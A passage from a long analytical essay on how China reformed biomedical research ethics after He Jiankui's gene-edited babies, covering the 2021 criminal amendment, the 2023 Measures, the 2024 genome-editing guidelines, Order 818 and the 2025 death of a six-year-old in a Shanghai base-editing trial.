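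Yan and Mitcham's most specific objection was that nobody had made a serious effort to learn the views of Bai Hualin, the AIDS charity through which He Jiankui found his volunteers, or those of its clients. According to them, the charity screened out people who did not meet his criteria and introduced 50 to him. Their objection is somewhat overstated, because Caixin Global's *He Jiankui Used AIDS Network to Recruit 200 Couples for Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) drew on an interview with the charity's director, who uses the pseudonym Bai Hua, within days of the announcement. Caixin's figure of 200 families may refer to everyone who was interested, and the 50 to those who remained after screening.

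Interviewing people about recruitment is different from giving them a say in policy, however, and the couples themselves were hardly heard from. They could have explained why the offer attracted them and what they understood of the consent form. Under Macklin's rule, a charity that had recruited for a trial could not help to oversee it, but investigators could still question its staff and clients.

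### The *National Science Review* forum

Scientists and ethicists in China discussed many of the same remedies in a forum organised by the journal *National Science Review*. The neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo chaired the forum. Qiu, Zhai and Duan took part, as did the AI researcher Zeng Yi and Sun Qiang, who led a programme to clone monkeys. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, published the discussion in October 2020, though the participants spoke before the government had launched its planned national ethics committee.

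Huang Junjiu, whose team had edited nonviable human embryos in 2015, was also on the panel. Joy Zhang writes in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* that two ministries had asked Zhai to draft the response to Huang's experiment, and that Chinese bioethicists cleared him after a divided debate.

Zhai told the panel that the government had decided on a tiered system that would match ethics review to risk. Hospitals and institutes could no longer give final approval to studies of medium or high risk, which would also need approval from a provincial, municipal or ministerial committee. In February 2019 she had told Zhang Zhihao of China Daily that scientists had reached no consensus on such a system. The new plan was more practical than the summer essay's proposal of three reviews for every project.

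Jia supported higher review, saying that the hospital committee in Shenzhen had approved He Jiankui's experiment without understanding genome editing. Duan agreed that a local hospital should not judge such work. Nobody mentioned that the official investigators had said the approval was forged. If it was, the committee's lack of expertise made no difference in this case, although it is still a good reason not to leave such decisions to a hospital.

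Zhai blamed some violations on divided responsibility and wanted a "seamless connection" between the ministries, a milder request than the four had made in *Nature*, where they wanted the State Council to take over. Qiu added that military hospitals and institutions needed better supervision. Zhai agreed, and noted that the military had its own training standards, as did the health, science and education ministries. The published accounts of the *Nature* comment mention public and private centres but not military ones. If a reform omitted military centres, researchers could use them to avoid the civilian rules.

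Qiu recalled that when he helped to draft a state programme for high technology, some policymakers thought it was time to advance science and too early to discuss ethics. He had also heard the argument that strict oversight abroad gave China a chance to move faster with looser rules. Duan confirmed that some scientists and policymakers still regarded lower ethical requirements as a competitive advantage. These are recollections and impressions, but both had dealt with such officials, and their accounts help to explain the "resistance" criticised in the *Nature* comment.

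Huang and Sun offered Britain as a counterexample. Huang argued that Britain had built a regulatory system for reproductive research that allowed it to move ahead of the United States, and Sun attributed the British lead to open discussion. Clear rules can help scientists by defining what they may do and by reassuring the public. But this argument would not persuade someone who wanted to do what the British rules forbid, or remove the financial temptation. Qiu therefore wanted to revoke policies that only encouraged scientists to make money.

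Duan also questioned Yan and Mitcham's account of open debate. He said policymakers did not want ethical problems to grow into scandals about how China managed science, so "heated public discussion" may not have been encouraged.

Huang admitted that his college's compulsory safety courses covered instruments, biosafety and chemical fires but hardly any ethics. He thought students should learn ethics as undergraduates, because a scientist who already ran a laboratory might not listen. Zhai warned that many organisations training and certifying committee members had little ability to teach practical skills and wasted a lot of money.

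She also gave a reason for training journalists, which the *Nature* comment had proposed. She said that international pressure on China over research ethics often began with "unauthentic reports by journalists". Some early coverage of the twins was poor, but a journalist had exposed He Jiankui when the official checks had failed. Training meant to protect China's reputation could make reporters less willing to expose similar cases.

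Qiu again argued for ethical inquiry before action and for specific rules for each emerging technology. Duan agreed, but wanted the rules to address concrete problems, such as whether people can interpret an algorithm before it is widely used. Zeng added that AI regulators must supervise products as well as researchers, since harm can arise at any stage from research to application. A review that ends when a study is approved would miss much of this harm. Sun described a similar weakness in animal research, where ethics reviews were "easy to pass", and called for follow-up inspections and outside accreditation of ethics committees.

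The panel was small and its members had agreed to discuss ethics, so their views may not be typical of Chinese scientists. They accepted most of the remedies they discussed, with little argument. Nobody raised the wider inquiry or the possible role of officials in He Jiankui's experiment.

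## What became of the proposals, 2019 to 2026

Chinese legislators and ministries rewrote much of the law on biomedical research after May 2019, but the four authors can be linked to only part of that work. Some of it had begun before their comment appeared. The National Health Commission published draft rules in February 2019, and Joy Zhang and Lei write that it started revising its 2016 measures on ethics review within a couple of months of He Jiankui's announcement. Lei later advised on that revision, and Zhai helped to write guidelines on genome editing. Other parts of the law often changed in the direction the four had wanted, but this does not show that they influenced those changes.

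### The verdict and the authors' reply

In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. Lei and Qiu responded the next month on the Hastings Center's forum, in *He Jiankui's Crime is More than Illegal Medical Practice* (2020). They had learned of the sentence from Xinhua, because the court released nothing. They found the reported wording ambiguous and wrote that the public had a right to know more.

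Lei and Qiu called it "ridiculous" that the birth of the first gene-edited babies was treated as a case of illegal medical practice, but they understood the court's reasoning. Article 336 of the Criminal Law punishes people who carry out medical activities without a licence. A clinical trial can count as a medical activity, and neither He Jiankui nor his accomplices had a licence. The court also blamed them for breaking regulations and research ethics, though no civil or criminal law made those breaches an offence. Lei and Qiu thought the judges might have cited the breaches to fill this legal gap, and praised the judges for doing so. On the court's reasoning, a licensed doctor could have implanted the same embryos without committing the crime for which He Jiankui was imprisoned.

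Lei and Qiu had fewer complaints about the procedure. The defendants had lawyers and could speak, and relatives, legislators and journalists attended the sentencing. Lei and Qiu also welcomed the ministries' separate penalties, which were a lifetime ban on work in assisted reproduction and a ban on applying for public research money. They repeated that the couples' consent was invalid. They now described the 280,000 yuan as a payment for secrecy, although the consent form had offered it for costs.

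### New laws and a national committee

The legislature was then drafting a Civil Code, and Lei and Qiu expected the Code to set conditions for heritable genome editing. They announced that bioethicists and legal scholars would meet on 12 January 2020 to discuss which ethical requirements to propose. Article 1009 of the Code, passed that May, is more general than they had hoped. It requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and state rules, and not to endanger health, offend morality or harm the public interest. Peng and colleagues conclude that researchers who violate it can face civil liability.

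An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021, dealt with the problem the verdict had exposed. Xue and Shang (2022) explain in *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* that it is now a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and the most serious up to seven. Zhai had asked for criminal liability in May 2019, and the amendment imposes it whether or not the offender is a doctor. The maximum sentence is lower than those Liu cited for Britain and France. The offence is implanting the embryo, so it does not cover laboratory research on edited embryos.

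The government also created a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Peng and colleagues date it to October 2019, while Joy Zhang and Lei give 2020. The earlier date may refer to the formal decision and the later one to the start of its work. The committee began as an advisory and coordinating body of the State Council, which partly met the four authors' request that the State Council take charge of research. In 2023 it lost its administrative function and became an academic expert committee. Even before then, Peng and colleagues found it unclear which agency was responsible for heritable genome editing and noted that China still had no single law on the subject.

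In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by CSET, 2022). The Opinions concede that China's ethics governance systems are incomplete and unevenly developed across fields. They make universities, laboratories and other research institutions mainly responsible for ethics review, with the science ministry supervising. That leaves much of the work with the institutions whose conflicts of interest had worried Lei and colleagues. According to Xue and Shang, the principles include "ethical priority", which calls for ethical evaluation before a project begins. This is very close to *lunli xianxing*, the rule of ethically thinking ahead that Zhai, Lei and Qiu had defended in 2019. The resemblance suggests that their ideas, or ideas they shared with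 others, had reached the drafters.

The Opinions extended ethics review to artificial intelligence, which the authors' summer essay had mentioned only for its medical uses. In April 2026 ten government departments issued trial rules for AI, which Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) describes as focused on human well-being, fairness and controllability. An explanation in 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) lists three kinds of project that need a second review by outside experts: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the institution's committee then makes the final decision. A pilot programme followed in May. On 27 November 2026 China founded a national science and technology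 ethics society at Fudan University in Shanghai to work on standards, advice and training. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) traces the society to the 2022 Opinions.

None of these laws dealt with the three children born from He Jiankui's experiments. In 2022, the year He left prison, Lei and Qiu expanded on the 2019 request for lifelong monitoring. They proposed a dedicated research centre to look after the children's well-being, and regular sequencing of their genomes to check for harmful changes. Sequencing might give early warning of an illness, but it might also find changes that nobody could interpret.

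### The 2023 Measures

Lei's influence is easiest to document in the 2023 Measures, China's rules for the ethical review of life science and medical research involving humans. She advised the drafters in a series of expert consultations. In March 2023, Joy Zhang and Lei called the Measures arguably the most important national legislation on bioethics since 2018.

The Measures apply to universities, research institutes and medical institutions, including those that work with companies. They cover research on embryos, human tissue, health records and personal data, and require special caution with heritable genome editing. Institutions must adequately fund and staff their ethics committees, and must regularly train their scientists. The rules specify what a consent form must contain. Researchers face penalties if they fail to report progress to the committee, or if they use or fabricate one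 hospital's approval for work in another, as He Jiankui did.

Joy Zhang and Lei also found gaps in the Measures, which do not directly address privately funded research, even though private companies can also collect health data and He Jiankui had raised his own money. Studies that use public data, anonymised information or existing samples can be exempt from review, unless they involve embryos, reproductive cells or reproduction. Zhang and Lei thought these exemptions were safe enough while such research took place in hospitals and universities with codes of conduct, but risky once it spread beyond them.

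The third gap is in the national research database. Researchers must record their studies there but do not have to register them, so an entry can go unreviewed, as He Jiankui's did in 2018. The database falls short of the public registry that "Reboot ethics governance in China" proposed. Its entries could help investigators afterwards, but nobody has the job of checking them to stop a dangerous study.

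### The meeting with He Jiankui

Joy Zhang and Lei thought that closing these gaps would not be enough. They argued that officials and academics treated the affair as a national disgrace and a politically sensitive subject, so few people in China discussed it openly. The restrictions on He Jiankui's research after his release were still not public. He was promoting a new gene therapy venture for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and hardly anyone in China challenged his claims. Zhang and Lei also criticised a closed meeting about him at Harvard in 2022, because secrecy abroad seemed to legitimise secrecy in China.

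On 11 February 2023 they held an open online discussion on CRISPR and invited He Jiankui and three other Chinese scientists to speak. About 110 people from 13 countries attended, at least 70 of them Chinese academics. The organisers knew that he might use the event for publicity, but because he was recruiting patients, they thought even a refusal to answer would be useful. He refused to discuss his past work or take questions from the audience.

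Joy Zhang and Lei report that Chinese media then challenged his new research for the first time, and that he stopped marketing it to patients online. They were judging their own event, and he may have had other reasons to stop, but what happened is consistent with their argument that public questions can restrain a scientist in ways that unpublished restrictions cannot. On 2 March more than 200 bioethicists, lawyers, scientists and patient representatives met online, and the speakers later endorsed a statement condemning his gene therapy research.

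In a comment beneath the essay, Qiu disagreed with parts of it, though not with the case for open debate. He objected to the phrase "Chinese bioethics", asking whether there was also a British bioethics or a Chinese physics. He said a handful of people in China wanted to rebuild bioethics on Confucian principles because they considered its present principles Western. He also complained that the essay left out ethics dumping, the practice of taking research to countries with weaker oversight, and the part played by He Jiankui's American supervisor. These two complaints continue the argument of the four authors' February 2019 essay.

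### The 2024 guidelines and Order 818

In 2024 the national ethics committee issued guidelines on human genome editing that repeated the ban on reproductive use and distinguished editing that affects only the patient from editing that can pass to later generations. Joy Zhang, in a commentary for BioNews, a British genetics publication, names Zhai as a key author and describes the guidelines as clearly favourable to research. Zhai told a Chinese interviewer that the guidelines were meant to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on heritable editing. That is consistent with the four authors' position in February 2019, when they asked only for a moratorium.

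In another respect, Zhai's position seems to have softened. She, Lei and Qiu rejected the permissive "proactionary" principle in their summer essay, while the 2024 guidelines call for balancing it with precaution. However, the guidelines may reflect a compromise among several drafters.

Joy Zhang's main criticism was that the guidelines instruct scientists to "do good" without addressing who defines it. They do not discuss how new therapies could worsen the stigma attached to disability, a subject to which the 2019 comment devoted a whole proposal. She mentioned Chinese gene therapy for congenital deafness, in a country with more than 27 million deaf people and reportedly one lawyer who uses sign language. The guidelines also require special ethics training for researchers who edit human genomes, but do not specify what it should contain or who is qualified to give it.

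In September 2025 the State Council issued Order 818, its regulation on clinical research and use of new biomedical technologies, which took effect on 1 May 2026. Because it comes from the State Council, it outranks the departmental rules that had proved weak in 2018. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the new rules limit trials to top-tier hospitals, tighten manufacturing standards and increase penalties.

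In *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (roughly, "A six-year-old girl dies in gene therapy"), Qi Zhi (齐智, 2026) describes further provisions. Researchers must explain a study in terms that participants or their guardians can understand, and may not obtain consent through deception, pressure or inducements. If they change the purpose, methods or participants of a study, the hospital's academic and ethics committees must review it again. Researchers must also pause and reassess the work when a major risk or serious reaction appears.

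Order 818 seems weaker on government approval than the National Health Commission's 2019 draft on the same subject. The draft required government approval before any such clinical research began, and put high-risk work, including gene editing, directly under the commission. Qi Zhi writes that Order 818 requires researchers to follow a plan they have recorded, and the word used for "recorded" is the Chinese term for filing.

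| Proposal of 2019 | What was enacted | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and severe penalties | Prison for implanting edited embryos (2021); Order 818 | A single law on heritable editing |
| Public registry of trials | Compulsory recording in a national database (2023) | A duty to review and approve each entry |
| Monitoring of research centres and clinics | Progress reports to ethics committees (2023) | Checks that do not rely on researchers' own reports |
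| Ethics education | Training duties for institutions (2023) and genome-editing researchers (2024) | Clear standards for the genome-editing training |
| An end to prejudice against disabled people | Nothing in the 2024 guidelines | Any treatment of stigma in those guidelines |
| Research under the State Council | National committee; Order 818 | A national committee with administrative powers |

### The death at Xinhua Hospital

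In July 2023 the parents of a young girl approached Qiu Zilong (not the bioethicist Qiu Renzong), a neuroscientist at the medical school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The girl had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that slowed her development but did not threaten her life. A single wrong letter in her CHD3 gene had caused it. Qiu Zilong's team designed a base editor, a more precise relative of CRISPR-Cas9 that changes one DNA letter, to correct the error in her brain cells. Because the treatment targeted brain cells, it was not heritable genome editing.

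The study was an investigator-initiated trial, a type that researchers or doctors start and their hospital approves, without approval from the national drug regulator. National rules for such trials had taken effect in October 2024. The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved this trial on 2 January 2025. According to the official notice published by China Central Television in November 2026, the committee had asked for more safety data but approved the trial without receiving them.

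The monkey toxicology results arrived on 17 February. Qi Zhi reports that all four macaques had moderate to severe liver damage and that one on a high dose also had kidney damage. Qiu Zilong's team failed to tell the head of the clinical trial promptly, and the family signed the consent form on 20 February. The form mentioned serious complications but, according to the notice, did not emphasize the risk of death enough.

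On 24 March doctors injected viruses carrying the editor into the girl's spinal fluid. She died on 31 March, aged six, of a complication in which clots damage the small blood vessels. Two days later the ethics committee attributed her death to the therapy and ordered the study to end.

*Nature* published the team's animal experiments on 18 February 2026, in a paper that did not mention the girl's death or the monkey safety report. That July, Borrell (2026) revealed the death in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers. The parents had asked the researchers to withdraw the *Nature* paper, and told Borrell they had not realised how unusual and dangerous many of the arrangements were.

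Shanghai's investigators published their findings on 13 November 2026. They found undisclosed conflicts of interest but no fabricated data. The family had paid 5.34 million yuan towards the research, most of it to the companies that made the viruses and tested the treatment on animals. Members of the team had also accepted money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan. Yang, the paper's first author, received 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor, and Qiu Zilong received liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan.

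The authorities dismissed both men from their posts and barred them from government science projects for five years. They demoted the head of the clinical trial, who also ran the hospital's research department. The Party gave a serious warning to the chair of the ethics committee, who was then a vice-president of the hospital. These overlapping roles match the weakness Zou and colleagues described, since the chair helped run the hospital whose research the committee had to judge.

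Qiu Zilong had earlier been a critic in such a scandal, having written the November 2018 open letter in which Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn 'crazy' and 'unethical' gene-editing experiment* quotes his complaint that the project had experimented on people "without proving it's safe".

Other deaths came to light after Borrell's investigation. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died in August 2025 after a gene-editing treatment from the Shanghai company HuidaGene, which attributed the death to a severe immune reaction. Another death occurred in a trial of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics.

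### When the institution approves

Joy Zhang (2026), in *Governing at speed?*, finds the Xinhua and HuidaGene trials more worrying than He Jiankui's experiment. He Jiankui worked at a young university, partly while on sabbatical, and flagrantly broke the rules, so other scientists could treat him as a rogue. The two later trials had their institutions' approval and took place in Shanghai, where ethics review was comparatively well established, after years of reform intended to strengthen it. She argues that more rules against rogue scientists would not have helped if ethics committees lacked the authority or resources to restrain their own institutions.

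The official findings support much of this. The committee at Xinhua Hospital recognised that the evidence was incomplete and approved the trial anyway. But Qiu Zilong's team did not then follow the rules, because it held back the monkey results. A stronger committee would still have needed a way to get them.

Joy Zhang also writes that the hospital kept recruiting publicly after the committee had linked the death to the treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the official statement that the committee ordered the study to end. Borrell found that the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry, had not changed for more than a year. An outdated entry could explain the discrepancy, but would not excuse the hospital for leaving it up.

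Both children died before Order 818 took effect, so their deaths do not show whether it works. Its requirement to pause when a major risk appears might have applied to the monkey results. Its requirement to repeat the review when the plan changes probably would not have applied, because a bad result in animals does not change the written plan. Either way, someone would have had to report the results to people who could stop the trial.

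For this reason Joy Zhang wants protected ways to report failures, rewards for long-term work rather than quick success, and more authority for ethics committees. She suspects that political pressure to contain bad news makes disclosure harder, and notes that foreign media exposed both deaths. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, Jane Qiu (2026) reports that several researchers told her Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to trial participants. The founder of a rare-disease organisation told her she knew of other trials with unreported deaths, but would speak only anonymously for fear of political repercussions.
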